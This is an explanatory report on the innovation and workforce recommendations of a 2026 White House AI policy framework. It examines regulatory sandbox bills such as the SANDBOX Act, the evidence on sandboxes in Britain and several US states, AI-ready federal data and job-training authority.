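# Innovation and AI-Ready Workforce Recommendations in the March 2026 White House AI Framework

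## What do the innovation and workforce sections ask Congress to do?

The National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence (the Framework) is a four-page list of requests, in seven sections, that the White House sent to Congress on 20 March 2026. In *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, a client note from the law firm Holland & Knight, Crossan, Franco and Serafino (2026) explain that the Framework creates no legal obligations and directs no agency to act. Congress may enact all, part or none of it.

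Section V, "Enabling Innovation and Ensuring American AI Dominance", and Section VI, "Educating Americans and Developing an AI-Ready Workforce", each contain three requests to Congress. The other sections cover children, communities and energy costs, copyright, free speech, and overriding state AI laws. Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026) counts 27 recommendations in total, so these six are a little under a quarter.

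Some accounts give the Framework six parts instead of seven because the press release of the same day, The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils National AI Legislative Framework* (2026), lists "six key objectives" and then treats uniform national rules as the condition for all six to succeed. A separate White House "framework" on AI is a voluntary scheme for testing the most advanced models. Officials finalised it in August 2026 and did not release it to the public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

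### Where the recommendations came from

Much of Sections V and VI goes back to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, which President Trump had ordered that January through Executive Order 14179. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025) counts more than 90 near-term federal actions in the plan. Most were tasks for executive agencies, some explicitly under existing legal authority.

The administration needed Congress to override state AI laws because an executive order cannot repeal a state statute. A federal law can displace state law on the same subject, which is called preemption. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, describes the proposal for AI as Congress replacing state-level laws with national standards. Congress had already refused to do this more than once. In mid-2025, Senator Ted Cruz tried to put a moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, but the Senate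 voted it down 99–1, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group.

Trump returned to the subject on 11 December 2025 with Executive Order 14365, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). (Crossan and colleagues mistakenly give it the title of the earlier order.) Section 8 told the Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, David Sacks, and the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology, Michael Kratsios, to write a legislative recommendation for a uniform federal policy that would preempt conflicting state laws. Kratsios also directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP). Six days after the Framework came out, Sacks said he was stepping down to co-chair the president's council of science and technology advisers, Reuters reported.

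The order justifies preemption on the grounds that fifty state regimes make compliance harder, especially for start-ups. Trump also called for a national framework that protects children, prevents censorship, respects copyright and safeguards communities. These four goals match Sections I to IV of the Framework. The order does not mention sandboxes, federal datasets or job training. The AI Action Plan covers all three, and it is more detailed than the Framework on nearly every point the two share. Comparing them shows which of the plan's proposals the White House sent to Congress and which it omitted.

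### The six requests

Section V of the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opens with the general aims of removing barriers to innovation, speeding up the use of AI across sectors, and giving broad access to testing environments. It then makes three requests of Congress.

**Sandboxes.** The Framework recommends that Congress establish "regulatory sandboxes for AI applications". A regulatory sandbox is a programme that lets a firm test a product under supervision for a limited time, with specified rules waived or relaxed. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an archive copy of the earlier plan, lists the Food and Drug Administration and the Securities and Exchange Commission as agencies that would help run the sandboxes, and would have participants commit to sharing their data and results openly. The Framework includes neither provision. It also does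 not specify which rules a sandbox could waive or who would pay if a test hurt someone.

**Federal data.** The Framework asks Congress to "provide resources" so that companies and universities can get federal datasets in AI-ready formats and train models on them. Data is AI-ready if a machine can find, read and interpret it without manual repair, and if its origin, meaning and permitted use are documented. A scanned table in a government PDF is not AI-ready, even though anyone may download it. The AI Action Plan concentrated on scientific datasets, promised to respect privacy and confidentiality, and proposed secure computing environments for restricted data. The Framework covers federal datasets in general and includes no such conditions. Existing privacy law would still apply unless Congress changed it.

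In the last recommendation in Section V, the White House opposes "any new federal rulemaking body" for AI and asks Congress to rely on existing regulators that know their sectors and on industry-led standards. These are voluntary technical standards written mainly by companies and experts in standards organisations.

Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Issues Legislative Recommendations for a Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) replaces the White House's term "rulemaking body" with "regulatory body", which is broader. A rulemaking body has legal power to issue binding regulations, unlike an office that only tests models or gives advice. The Commerce Department already has an office of the latter kind, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under the White House's wording, Congress could enlarge CAISI or set up a second testing office without going against the request,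 but that is much less clear under Mayer Brown's wording.

Section VI is based on the premise that American workers must benefit from AI-driven growth, and that access to AI products is not enough. It too has three requests for Congress.

**AI training.** The framework asks Congress to use "non-regulatory methods" to ensure that existing education, job training and worker support programmes, including apprenticeships, "affirmatively incorporate AI training". "Ensure" suggests a requirement, but "non-regulatory" appears to rule out a mandate on schools or training providers, which leaves mostly funding and persuasion. For example, the AI Action Plan directed the Labor, Education and Commerce Departments and the National Science Foundation to make AI skills a core objective of existing funding streams. It also called for the Treasury to clarify that employers could often reimburse workers for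 AI courses tax-free. It is less clear whether conditions on federal grants are "non-regulatory", because accepting a grant is formally voluntary but a training provider that depends on it has little choice. The White House did not define the term, so Congress would have to decide whether such conditions count.

**Research on jobs.** The White House wants more federal research on "task-level workforce realignment", the changes that AI brings about in the work people do. Task-level research measures the separate tasks that make up a job, such as a paralegal's drafting, filing and talking to clients. AI may take over one of these tasks and leave the others alone, and a count of paralegals would miss the change. The AI Action Plan assigned this research to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, along with a new AI Workforce Research Hub in the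 Labor Department.

The plan's chapter on workers repeatedly mentions displacement, meaning the loss of jobs or hiring because AI does the work. The Framework never uses the word, and it omits the plan's proposal to fund rapid retraining for people whose jobs AI has displaced. The Framework does not cancel the plan, so the Labor Department can continue with it, but the White House asked Congress for nothing aimed specifically at displaced workers.

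The framework says Congress should "bolster capabilities" at land-grant institutions so that they can provide technical assistance, launch demonstration projects and develop AI programmes for young people. These are universities and colleges designated under federal acts of 1862, 1890 or 1994, with duties of teaching, research and public outreach. The AI Action Plan's chapter on workers contains no similar request.

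None of the six recommendations specifies funding, a responsible agency, a deadline or definitions. CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, an analysis from a Georgetown University research centre, finds that Section V leaves open how Congress should stimulate innovation or speed up deployment. It adds that Section VI does not emphasise steps to improve AI literacy, the basic ability to understand, use and judge AI tools. Senator Marsha Blackburn released a 291-page draft AI bill two days before the Framework appeared. Crossan and colleagues note that it would require employers to report AI's effects on jobs.

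The vagueness may be deliberate, since CSET reads the Framework as an opening move in a negotiation. CSET also thinks the request for task-level research could win support from both parties. However, a $5 million pilot and a $5 billion programme would both "bolster capabilities" at land-grant institutions, so nobody can yet say what that request would cost or what would count as meeting it.

### Authorising, appropriating and directing

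Congress can "support" or "expand" something in three legally different ways. *Authorizations and the Appropriations Process* (Saturno 2023), a Congressional Research Service guide, describes the first two. An authorisation is a law that gives the government power to act. It can create an agency or a programme and set its rules, but it provides no money. An appropriation is a law that lets an agency commit and spend funds for stated purposes, usually for a limited period. Congress can also direct an agency to use its existing powers or money in a particular way.

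Congress is supposed to authorise a programme before appropriating money for it, but in practice it can keep funding programmes after their authorisation expires. The five-year authorisation of the main federal job-training law, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014 (WIOA), ended in 2019, according to *Continuing Resolution passes without WIOA reauthorization* (2024), a notice from NAWB, the association of local workforce boards. Congress has not renewed it but still funds its programmes. The Department of Labor's *The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act Program Year 2026 Funding* shows that this year's money comes from an appropriations act of 3 February 2026. Saturno explains that this is lawful because the requirement to authorise first is only a House and Senate rule, and an appropriation made without prior authorisation in effect carries its own.

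Congress can also authorise spending without providing the money. A 2026 bill to renew WIOA would authorise about $948 million for its youth programme, roughly 3% less than a 2024 version of the bill. The National Skills Coalition, which campaigns for job training, objects to the cut but points out that the bill appropriates nothing, so its figures signal priorities. Members of Congress could therefore vote to add AI training to WIOA without giving training providers any money to teach it.

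Each of the six requests needs its own mixture:

| Request | What Congress would mainly have to do |
|---|---|
| Regulatory sandboxes | Authorise. An agency may be able to relax its own rules, but it needs permission to waive a requirement that Congress wrote into statute. |
| AI-ready federal datasets | Appropriate. Agencies already hold the data; cleaning and documenting it takes staff and money. |
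| No new rulemaking body | Refrain from authorising one. Supporting existing regulators may take direction or funds. |
| AI training in existing programmes | Direct, by changing what the programmes are for or which applicants get priority. Appropriate, if AI training is to come on top of what they teach now. |
| Task-level research | Direct the statistical agencies, and appropriate money for any new surveys. |
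| Land-grant institutions | Appropriate, and authorise any programme that current law does not cover. |

The table also helps to explain why the White House asked Congress to act on matters that the AI Action Plan had already assigned to agencies. A president can direct agencies within existing law, but cannot appropriate money or waive a statute. Kratsios said that innovators need certainty about how they may develop their products, and that "it's something that only Congress can provide" (Bloomberg Government, *Trump's AI Advisers Urge Congress to Pass National Set of Rules*, 2026). The White House wanted a law by the end of 2026, according to GovCIO's *White House Set Sights on National AI Legislation by 2027*.

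### Preemption and the promise to workers

In Section VII, the White House asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", and the outcome would affect how much Sections V and VI achieve. States could not regulate AI development, unduly burden the use of AI for anything that is lawful without it, or penalise developers for what third parties do with their models. A federal sandbox waiver for a medical AI product, for example, would not lift state rules on that product, so without preemption the sandbox may be of little use in a strict state. The request for no new rulemaking body would also matter more with preemption, because wherever states had to withdraw, AI-specific oversight would rest on existing federal agencies and voluntary standards. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, their zoning powers, and control over their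 own use of AI, including in public education. They could therefore still decide how their public schools use AI, so a good part of Section VI would be unaffected. The effect on employment is less clear. CSET asks whether the protection for otherwise lawful activity would cover AI decision-making in areas such as hiring, which depends on how the law is drafted. Blackburn's bill would displace only state laws that conflict with its own protections, while the bipartisan House draft described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) puts a time limit on preemption.

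The administration links growth to training by arguing that fewer barriers will lead firms to adopt AI sooner, which will raise productivity and create new industries, with jobs that workers with AI skills can take. In the words of the White House release, workers are to "reap the rewards of AI-driven growth". The underlying premise, stated in the introduction to the AI Action Plan, is that AI will improve Americans' lives by "complementing their work—not replacing it". CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints that introduction with comments from the think tank's staff. One commentator, Sam Howell, says the Biden administration mostly funded the skills needed to build advanced AI, and she expects the Trump administration to favour the skills needed to use it.

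The argument holds only if AI complements most workers and the training leads to better jobs. Neither is obvious, and critics say the two sections offer little to workers who don't benefit from the growth. The AI Action Plan's chapter on workers is more cautious than its introduction. It includes money for retraining displaced workers and assigns the Labor Department's research hub to plan for "a range of potential AI impact levels".

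## How would a regulatory sandbox for AI work, and what have sandboxes achieved?

Many federal rules are older than the AI products they now govern. When OSTP asked the public which federal rules were holding AI back, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, gave the example of transport regulations, which are often written for vehicles with a human operator. *Ted Cruz Has a Detailed Plan to Loosen AI Regulations* (Kraus, 2026) describes two other replies. The Chamber of Commerce wanted to relax the requirement that lenders explain why they refused someone credit, because some AI models are hard to explain. Business Roundtable, which represents chief executives, wanted the Federal Reserve to exempt generative AI from its 2011 guidance on banks' quantitative models.

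A firm in this position cannot legally run the test that would show whether its product is safe without the rule, and the regulator has no data on what would happen if it relaxed the rule. A sandbox is meant to solve both problems by allowing a limited, supervised test.

It is hard to say how often firms get stuck like this. Kraus cites a 2025 survey in which 44% of US-based developers, and 59% of small European tech businesses developing AI, said regulation had delayed their products. A trade association commissioned the survey, and a delay does not by itself make a rule bad.

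### The parts of a sandbox

To enter a sandbox, a firm submits an application describing its product, naming the rule that hinders it and explaining how it will protect the people who take part. The regulator then selects firms using eligibility criteria. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator that opened the first sandbox, looks for products that are genuinely new and likely to benefit consumers. The regulator partly relaxes the rule for an accepted firm and imposes safeguards, such as a cap on customer numbers or a warning to users. The firm reports the results of the test. When the test ends, the firm must comply in full or withdraw the product, unless the regulator has changed the rule.

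Sandboxes differ in the relief they offer. An agency may waive a rule, promise not to enforce it, or only advise the firm on how to comply. Sandboxes under the EU's AI Act mostly give advice. A firm that follows the authority's guidance in good faith avoids administrative fines but remains liable for harm to others. Because these sandboxes mostly help firms obey the law, Congress can learn little from them about what happens when firms are allowed to ignore it.

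### Senator Cruz's SANDBOX Act

The Framework does not name a bill. The most detailed federal design is S. 2750, which Senator Ted Cruz introduced on 10 September 2025, six months before the Framework. *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership*, a press release from the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, presents the bill as the first piece of his own AI programme and notes that the AI Action Plan endorsed sandboxes. As of June 2026, the American Institute of Physics' tracking page, *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act* (2025), showed no co-sponsors and no action since the bill's introduction.

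Under the SANDBOX Act, firms would apply to OSTP, a White House office, rather than the agency whose rule they want waived (*S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025*, 2025, AGORA's plain-text copy of the official congressional text). OSTP would have a year from enactment to set up the programme. An applicant must come under federal jurisdiction and have a business incorporated or mainly based in the United States, or plan to establish one within 180 days of signing its agreement. The bill sets no limit on company size, so the largest AI companies could apply as well as start-ups.

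The definitions are broad. An AI product is anything that "uses or contains, in whole or in part" an AI system. Firms could also seek waivers for an "artificial intelligence development method", which means any business model or production method that makes some use of AI, even if the firm builds no models. A meat-packing plant that schedules its production lines with AI would seem to qualify.

The bill would open nearly every federal regulation to waiver. The American Prospect points out that it borrows a definition of "rule" with only three narrow exceptions, and sets no limit on how many rules one application may cover or how many applications one firm may file. The definition also covers agency guidance and regulations that Congress expressly ordered an agency to write. However, Steptoe's *A Proposed Framework for Enforcement Discretion Could Significantly Advance Deployment of AI*, a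 law firm's largely favourable reading of the bill, notes that OSTP could not waive statutes, and Kraus adds that state laws would also stay in force.

The agency responsible for the rule then weighs benefits against risks. The possible benefits are gains for consumers, efficiency in the applicant's business, economic opportunity, jobs and progress in AI. The bill joins these with "or", so a firm's own cost savings can apparently count as a benefit even if the public gains nothing. The risks are harm to health and safety, unfair or deceptive trade practices, and "economic damage", which the bill defines as tangible, physical harm to a consumer's property or assets. The list does not include discrimination or instability in financial markets. The agency must seek input from the private sector and technical experts, but the bill does not require it to invite public comment on individual applications.

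If the agency misses its deadline, OSTP presumes that the agency does not object. If the agency refuses, the firm can appeal to OSTP, which may grant the waiver anyway. OSTP can also apply for any waiver it thinks will advance AI in the United States. Kraus notes that if an agency turned down one of these applications, OSTP would rule on its own appeal. If OSTP wins the waiver, any firm can apply to use it by meeting the programme's conditions and signing an agreement, which is closer to suspending a rule for an industry than to testing a product.

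### A lender's application, day by day

Suppose a fictional lender, Alder Credit, uses a model that weighs thousands of variables to decide on personal loans. Regulation B, a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule, requires lenders to give the specific reasons for refusing credit, and telling an applicant that her score was too low is not enough. Alder wants to send refused applicants only their score. Its sandbox application would proceed as follows in the slowest ordinary case.

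| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | Alder sends OSTP a complete application that names the rule, the risks and its plan for reducing them. |
| 14 | OSTP forwards the application to the CFPB, on the last day allowed. |
| 104 | The CFPB's 90 days run out. If it has neither answered nor asked for more time, OSTP may proceed as if it had no objection. |
| 134 | The CFPB, having used its single 30-day extension, refuses. |
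| 144 | Alder appeals to OSTP. The bill sets no deadline for this, so the ten days are an assumption. |
| 204 | OSTP's 60 days for the appeal end. It finds that Alder has answered the CFPB's concerns, and approves. |
| 249 | OSTP sends Alder the written agreement, on the last day allowed. The waiver starts when the parties have signed. |

Alder would therefore get its waiver in about eight months over the regulator's objection. If the CFPB never replied, Alder could have the agreement by day 149. If the CFPB offered to approve a safer version, Alder would have 60 days to revise its application, and the CFPB would have another 60 to review it.

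The head of the agency is a party to the agreement along with OSTP, even if the agency opposed the waiver. The bill does not specify what happens if the CFPB's director refuses to sign.

During the test, Alder would have to post a notice on its website or somewhere similarly public that the product is experimental and may not work as intended, but it would not have to tell each applicant. It would have 72 hours to report any incident that harmed a consumer's health or safety, caused economic damage or amounted to an unfair or deceptive practice. A wrongly refused loan does no physical harm to property, so Alder might decide it had nothing to report. Alder would also have to submit regular reports 40 days into the waiver, 30 days after its halfway point and 30 days before it ends. In a two-year test, nearly a year would pass between the first report and the second.

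Alder could then ask for up to four two-year renewals, bringing the total to ten years. OSTP would have to agree unless circumstances had materially changed or Alder had broken its agreement and failed to correct the breach. The CFPB would have no formal say. OSTP could revoke the waiver early only for a breach of the agreement, after giving Alder at least 30 days to correct it. If customers were harmed even though Alder kept to the agreement, OSTP would have no express power to stop the test, so protecting them would depend heavily on how carefully the agencies drafted the agreement.

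However, the waiver might give Alder less protection than it hoped for. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the statute behind Regulation B, entitles refused applicants to specific reasons, and OSTP cannot waive a statute. The CFPB could not fine Alder for breaking the waived part of its regulation, but a refused applicant could still sue under the Act. The bill preserves consumers' existing rights to seek actual damages or an equitable remedy, such as a court order, but does not mention punitive damages, which the Act also allows. Where a duty exists only in a regulation, the customer keeps her right to sue, but the bill leaves unclear whether she can base her case on a rule that the government has waived.

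A firm could gain much more if its obstacle came from an agency's own regulation and no statute required it, because the waiver would then remove the obstacle completely at the federal level.

### From waiver to permanent repeal

Every May, OSTP would send Congress a "special message" recommending rules to amend or repeal. Any member could then introduce a joint resolution to make the changes. If a committee did not act on the resolution within ten legislative days, the resolution would move out of committee, and the House would debate it for two hours. Kraus explains that a simple majority in each chamber would be enough to pass it, with no filibuster in the Senate. The existing fast-track law, the Congressional Review Act, lets Congress overturn only recent rules. The SANDBOX Act would also cover older rules and would let Congress amend a rule without repealing it.

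OSTP is supposed to base these recommendations on the test results, choosing rules that firms have safely operated without. But the bill also requires OSTP to list any covered rule that it thinks Congress should repeal "for any reason". Read literally, this would let OSTP put a rule on the fast track even if no firm had tested a product without it. The two passages are hard to reconcile, and Congress would do well to clarify which one governs before passing the bill.

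Kraus instead objects that the bill does nothing to favour adapting a rule over abolishing it. Self-driving cars arguably need standards written for them, and a successful test without the old rule would not show what those standards should be.

### A sandbox run by the regulators

The House Financial Services Committee's *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025), a bill from Representative French Hill, has a narrower design with no White House role. Each federal financial regulator would set up an "AI Innovation Lab". A firm would have to propose another way of complying with a rule, limits on the test's size and an end date. It would also have to show that its plan would more likely than not meet the bill's standards. These include serving the public interest, protecting consumers or widening consumer access, and also posing no systemic risk to the financial system.

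Under this bill, Alder would apply directly to the CFPB. It could not simply ask to stop giving reasons, but it might offer to tell each refused applicant which changes would have got her the loan. The CFPB would have 120 days to answer and could take another 120. If it still had not answered, the application would be approved automatically, as in Cruz's bill. But if the CFPB refused, the White House could not overrule it. The CFPB could still act against fraud and unsafe practices during a test, and it could ask a court to halt a project that put consumers in immediate danger.

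Hill's bill would bar regulators from naming participating firms in their annual reports to Congress. Cruz's bill would require OSTP to name every firm with a waiver and hand over all the application materials. Neither bill adopts the AI Action Plan's idea that participants should share their data and results openly, and Cruz's explicitly protects trade secrets.

Senator Mike Rounds has a Senate version, with Democrat Martin Heinrich as co-sponsor. In PYMNTS's *Senator Reintroduces Bill to Create AI Regulatory Sandbox for Financial Services*, Rounds argues that a safe space for experiments would help regulators learn and firms innovate.

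### What the British sandbox did for firms

The FCA created its sandbox for financial technology firms in 2015. By 2022, 57 countries had sandboxes, according to *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022). Most of the good evidence still comes from Britain, and most of it is about money.

Giulio Cornelli and co-authors studied the sandbox in a working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. According to Finextra's *Sandboxes help fintech startups raise money*, they estimated that firms' probability of raising capital increased by about 50% after entry, and the amount they raised by about 15%, relative to firms that did not enter.

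Selection bias may distort this comparison, because the FCA picks promising firms, which attract investors anyway. If, for example, 60% of the firms it accepts and 30% of the firms it rejects would have found funding without its help, participants would look twice as successful even if the sandbox had no effect.

To reduce selection bias, Cornelli and his co-authors used the fact that the FCA admits firms in batches. They compared firms in the early batches with firms chosen later, which removes much of the bias because both groups had passed the same selection. The result also held when they compared participants with similar firms that never entered. Timing could still explain some of the result, because firms tend to apply when their product is nearly ready to launch, which is also when investors like to put money in. Comparing them with firms that were ready a year later does not fully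 solve this problem.

Hellmann and colleagues offer some evidence that sandbox firms did not merely take investment away from their competitors. They used data on the British sandbox to study the wider industry and found benefits that reached beyond the participating firms.

So the sandbox probably helped firms raise money, but that doesn't show that it helped their customers, because investors look for expected profit. A lender can become more profitable by reaching good borrowers whom the banks overlooked or by charging confused borrowers more, and both will attract investment. To find out whether customers benefited, a researcher would need to compare prices, refusals, complaints and losses among the sandbox firm's customers with those among similar people elsewhere.

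The SANDBOX Act would not produce that comparison, because it requires neither a comparison group nor an independent evaluator. Participants would report their own customer numbers, incidents and risks, and would describe the benefits of their waivers using whatever studies or financial figures they had. OSTP could collect reports on Alder for ten years without learning whether its borrowers were better off.

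The British funding result may also not carry over. Cornelli and his co-authors think the sandbox worked partly because investors knew that a respected regulator had examined the firm and was watching it. Investors would learn much less from a waiver that a firm got because an agency missed a deadline or because the White House overruled the agency. Such a waiver might still attract them by cutting the firm's costs, but the British studies were not designed to isolate that effect.

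### Utah, Texas and the EU

Sandboxes specifically for AI are newer, and the evidence on them consists more of examples than of measured results. A 2024 Utah law created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can sign "regulatory mitigation agreements" with individual firms. An early agreement covered ElizaChat, a mental-health app for teenagers. Another, announced in January 2026, lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew routine prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system works alone, and some drugs with a high risk of abuse are excluded.

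This is a sensible way to run a test, since the AI gets more freedom only after people have checked its work. But with only a few firms and no comparison group, the test cannot show whether patients do better or worse than they would have with a doctor. Utah's experience also suggests that a sandbox can lead to more regulation as well as less. The state's AI office also studied mental-health chatbots, and in 2025 the legislature passed a law that requires them to disclose that they are AI and restricts the sale of users' data.

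Texas's sandbox law took effect on 1 January 2026. The state's Department of Information Resources runs the programme, tests can last up to 36 months, and participants report every quarter. During a test, the state attorney general cannot punish a firm for breaking rules that have been waived for it, but the core prohibitions in the state's AI law still apply. A firm that entered on the first day could keep testing until the end of 2028, so there is little evidence of the programme's results yet.

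The EU's AI Act originally required every member state to have at least one national sandbox running by 2 August 2026, a plan Kraus called arguably the most significant effort anywhere. The EU has since postponed the deadline. Spain started early and in 2025 chose twelve high-risk AI systems for its sandbox, where the authorities help developers work out how to meet the Act's requirements. The main product so far is guidance on compliance, which may be useful to European firms but is not evidence for waiving rules in the United States.

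### The case against the SANDBOX Act, and the replies

In September 2026 the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, published *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*, which argues that the bill creates "an unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation" in the name of innovation. The bill's definitions give this charge considerable support. The waiver programme would be open to anything that uses AI "in part", and as more businesses use some AI, that comes close to covering everything. Some senators would openly go that far. The *PIONEER Act*, a Senate bill posted on Senator Mike Lee's website, would set up a similar programme that is not limited to AI.

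In a 2025 letter, the WGA, the screenwriters' union, made the related objection that a decade is far longer than anyone needs for a pilot. It also warned that the bill could arguably reach any law that covers an AI company. That goes too far, since the bill doesn't cover statutes, though it does cover the regulations that implement consumer, labour and environmental statutes.

James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform is more worried about favouritism. In *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, he argues that exemptions for individual businesses are a way to hand out political favours with little transparency or oversight. He is only partly right about transparency, because OSTP would have to publish its criteria and give Congress the names and paperwork every year, though Congress would usually see them after the waiver had taken effect. His concern about favours is stronger, because a White House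 office could overrule the agency that knows the rule best and would then decide on renewals without that agency.

Cruz replies that the bill makes regulation simpler for developers while preserving accountability. In Tech Policy Press' *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes Program to Waive Federal Regulations*, he also calls it the first step toward a wider AI framework that he says can "turbocharge economic activity". Elsewhere he has pointed to AI tools that help stroke patients and to the danger of China leading the industry. Kraus agrees that people are harmed when regulation slows down something useful, but observes that many of Cruz's arguments are for deregulating AI in general. If a rule is keeping a good medical tool from patients, that is a reason to change the rule, but it does not explain why OSTP should make the final decision on who gets an exemption.

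The bill's limits give supporters a better answer. Consumers can still sue, firms can still be prosecuted for anything the waiver does not name, and each firm must agree to terms that reduce the risks the agency has identified. Steptoe thinks the bill could be a powerful tool for companies in highly regulated industries, where a firm may otherwise never find out whether its product works in practice. Kraus adds that the bill may change less than either side expects, because the Trump administration is already withdrawing rules and guidance by other means.

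Public Citizen, a consumer group, joined 77 other organisations in opposing a financial sandbox that senators had put into the CLARITY Act, a cryptocurrency bill. In their letter of 31 July 2026 (Americans for Financial Reform, *Letters to Congress*, 2026), the groups accept that AI can cut costs, catch fraud and widen access to credit. But they argue that banks already use AI for lending, trading and customer service within existing law, so only products that would otherwise break the law need a waiver. They fear that AI lending systems will amplify discrimination and that people wrongly denied credit will have little or no way to get redress.

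That argument is strong where the law forbids discrimination or fraud. It is weaker against a rule that requires a human signature or a particular form, because a harmless product might break that rule too. JURIST's *Coalition pushes US Senate to remove AI sandbox provisions from CLARITY Act* (2026) reports supporters' view that firms need flexibility to develop new technology while regulators evaluate the risks. The groups opposing the provisions also warn of full waivers of civil rights and consumer protection laws. Hill's 2025 version, at least, is much narrower than that, since firms would ask for relief from a regulation and offer a substitute.

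The sandbox was section 10509 of the CLARITY Act, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Coalition Urges Senate Not to Let Companies Waive Financial Regulations for AI* (2026), which describes another letter opposing it. On 15 September 2026 the Senate voted 49 to 50 on advancing the bill, which needed 60 votes. But the vote is weak evidence of senators' views on AI sandboxes, because CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* attributes the Democrats' opposition to the cryptocurrency provisions.

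## What would it take to make federal datasets ready for AI?

Existing law already requires much of what the Framework recommends for federal data. The OPEN Government Data Act, which Congress passed in December 2018, requires agencies to keep their data in open, machine-readable formats, release what they lawfully can under an open licence, and list it in a public catalogue, Data.gov. Anyone can use the openly licensed data for free, including companies that want to train models on it.

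As written, the Act comes close to requiring AI-ready data. It defines "machine-readable" data as data a computer can easily process "without human intervention while ensuring no semantic meaning is lost". The Office of Management and Budget's guidance to agencies on following the Act, *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2025), also requires their inventories to give the name and definition of every variable.

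In practice, agencies have been slow. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued those instructions six years after the Act became law, following pressure from GAO, Congress's audit office. The National Archives' *Open Data* page dates the agency's plan to August 2025. In May 2026, *Implementing OMB M-25-05 in Wildland Fire* (Hannemann, 2026) was still explaining what "open by default" means.

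The Act also has a large exception for cost. Congressional Research Service's *The OPEN Government Data Act* explains that agencies may weigh the expense of converting data against its value to the public. OMB also applies the Act only to data with some structure, such as tables, so scanned reports probably fall outside it. An agency that now considers conversion too expensive might go ahead if Congress paid. The Framework therefore mainly adds money to current law, along with the new purpose of training AI models.

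### What AI-ready data consists of

The best official description of what this would take is the Department of Commerce's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Open Data* (2025), which the department wrote for its own data publishers. It says machine-readability is "no longer sufficient" because people increasingly get government figures through AI models that have to interpret them.

AI-ready data needs a consistent structure, so that a program can detect where each record begins and ends. It needs metadata, such as the unit and definition of each column. A provenance record should show who collected the data and what they changed afterwards. The data should also have a licence that software can read, a permanent identifier and a reliable download method. Users need to know how large the errors in the data are.

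Agencies can publish metadata that helps people find a dataset but not understand it. A catalogue entry may give the title, publisher and date without explaining a column headed "EST_B". The government's standard catalogue format provides those explanations only through a link to a separate data dictionary, so users lose them if the link breaks.

### One table, change by change

The Commerce Department wants an AI model to answer correctly when someone asks for the population of a town. A person can understand the layout of the Census Bureau's yearly spreadsheet of state populations at a glance, but a program may not. In the 2023 edition, a merged heading covers several years, the national and regional totals share a column with the states, and a dot before a name marks it as a state.

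| Change needed | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Move the title and notes out of the data, and give each column one plain name. | A program may read a footnote as a place, or lose track of which year a column covers. |
| Give each place and date its own row. | Software has to guess that "2023" in a heading is a date. |
| Add a column that labels each row as nation, region or state. | Adding up the 2023 column gives about a billion people, because it counts nearly everyone three times. |
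| Remove the dots and add official state codes, stored as text. | ".Georgia" does not match "Georgia" in another table, and Alabama's code, 01, turns into 1. |
| Define every figure. | A model may mistake the April 2020 starting figure for a July estimate, or assume that the national total includes Puerto Rico. |
| Record the edition and method, with a permanent identifier for each edition. | The 2023 edition put the July 2023 population at 334.9 million. The next edition raised it to 336.8 million, largely because the Bureau revised its immigration estimates. |
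| State the rights in machine-readable form. | A cautious developer may leave the table out, although federal works generally have no copyright in the United States. |
| Provide a stable address and the date of the next release. | A model may go on quoting an old edition. |
| Mark the margin of error as unknown. | The Bureau publishes none for these estimates, and a model may treat them as exact. |

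This is an easy case. The Bureau also publishes the estimates in a plainer file with codes, so a developer can skip several of these steps. Weather sensor data is harder to prepare because users need to know how each instrument was calibrated. The Energy Department's plan to digitise eight decades of nuclear research is harder still. *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (Department of Energy, 2026) lists that plan among the department's AI projects.

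The revised population figure also shows a weakness in the Framework's wording, which mentions only training. A model that learned the 2023 edition would keep giving the old number until someone retrained it. For facts that change, a model should usually look up the current table when someone asks. Commerce's guidance covers both uses, and Congress would do well to fund both.

### The programmes already under way

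The AI Action Plan contains several data projects that the Framework does not repeat. In AGORA's copy, the plan calls for minimum quality standards for scientific data used in AI training, and for agencies to credit researchers in grant reviews for datasets they have released. It also proposes exploring a programme to sequence the genomes of life on federal lands.

The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) audited the whole plan as of 27 August 2026. It found that seven of the 103 recommendations had a completed public output, 54 were partly implemented and nine were in progress. It could not verify the other 33. Progress was weaker where a recommendation depended on factors such as construction or new appropriations, which supports the White House's decision to ask Congress for resources.

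The largest data effort is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created in November 2025 through the order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The Energy Department is building a platform that combines federal scientific data with supercomputers and AI models. The order gave the department 120 days to choose its first datasets and plan how to digitise them, standardise their formats, and record their metadata and provenance. The department had 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show the platform working on at least one scientific problem.

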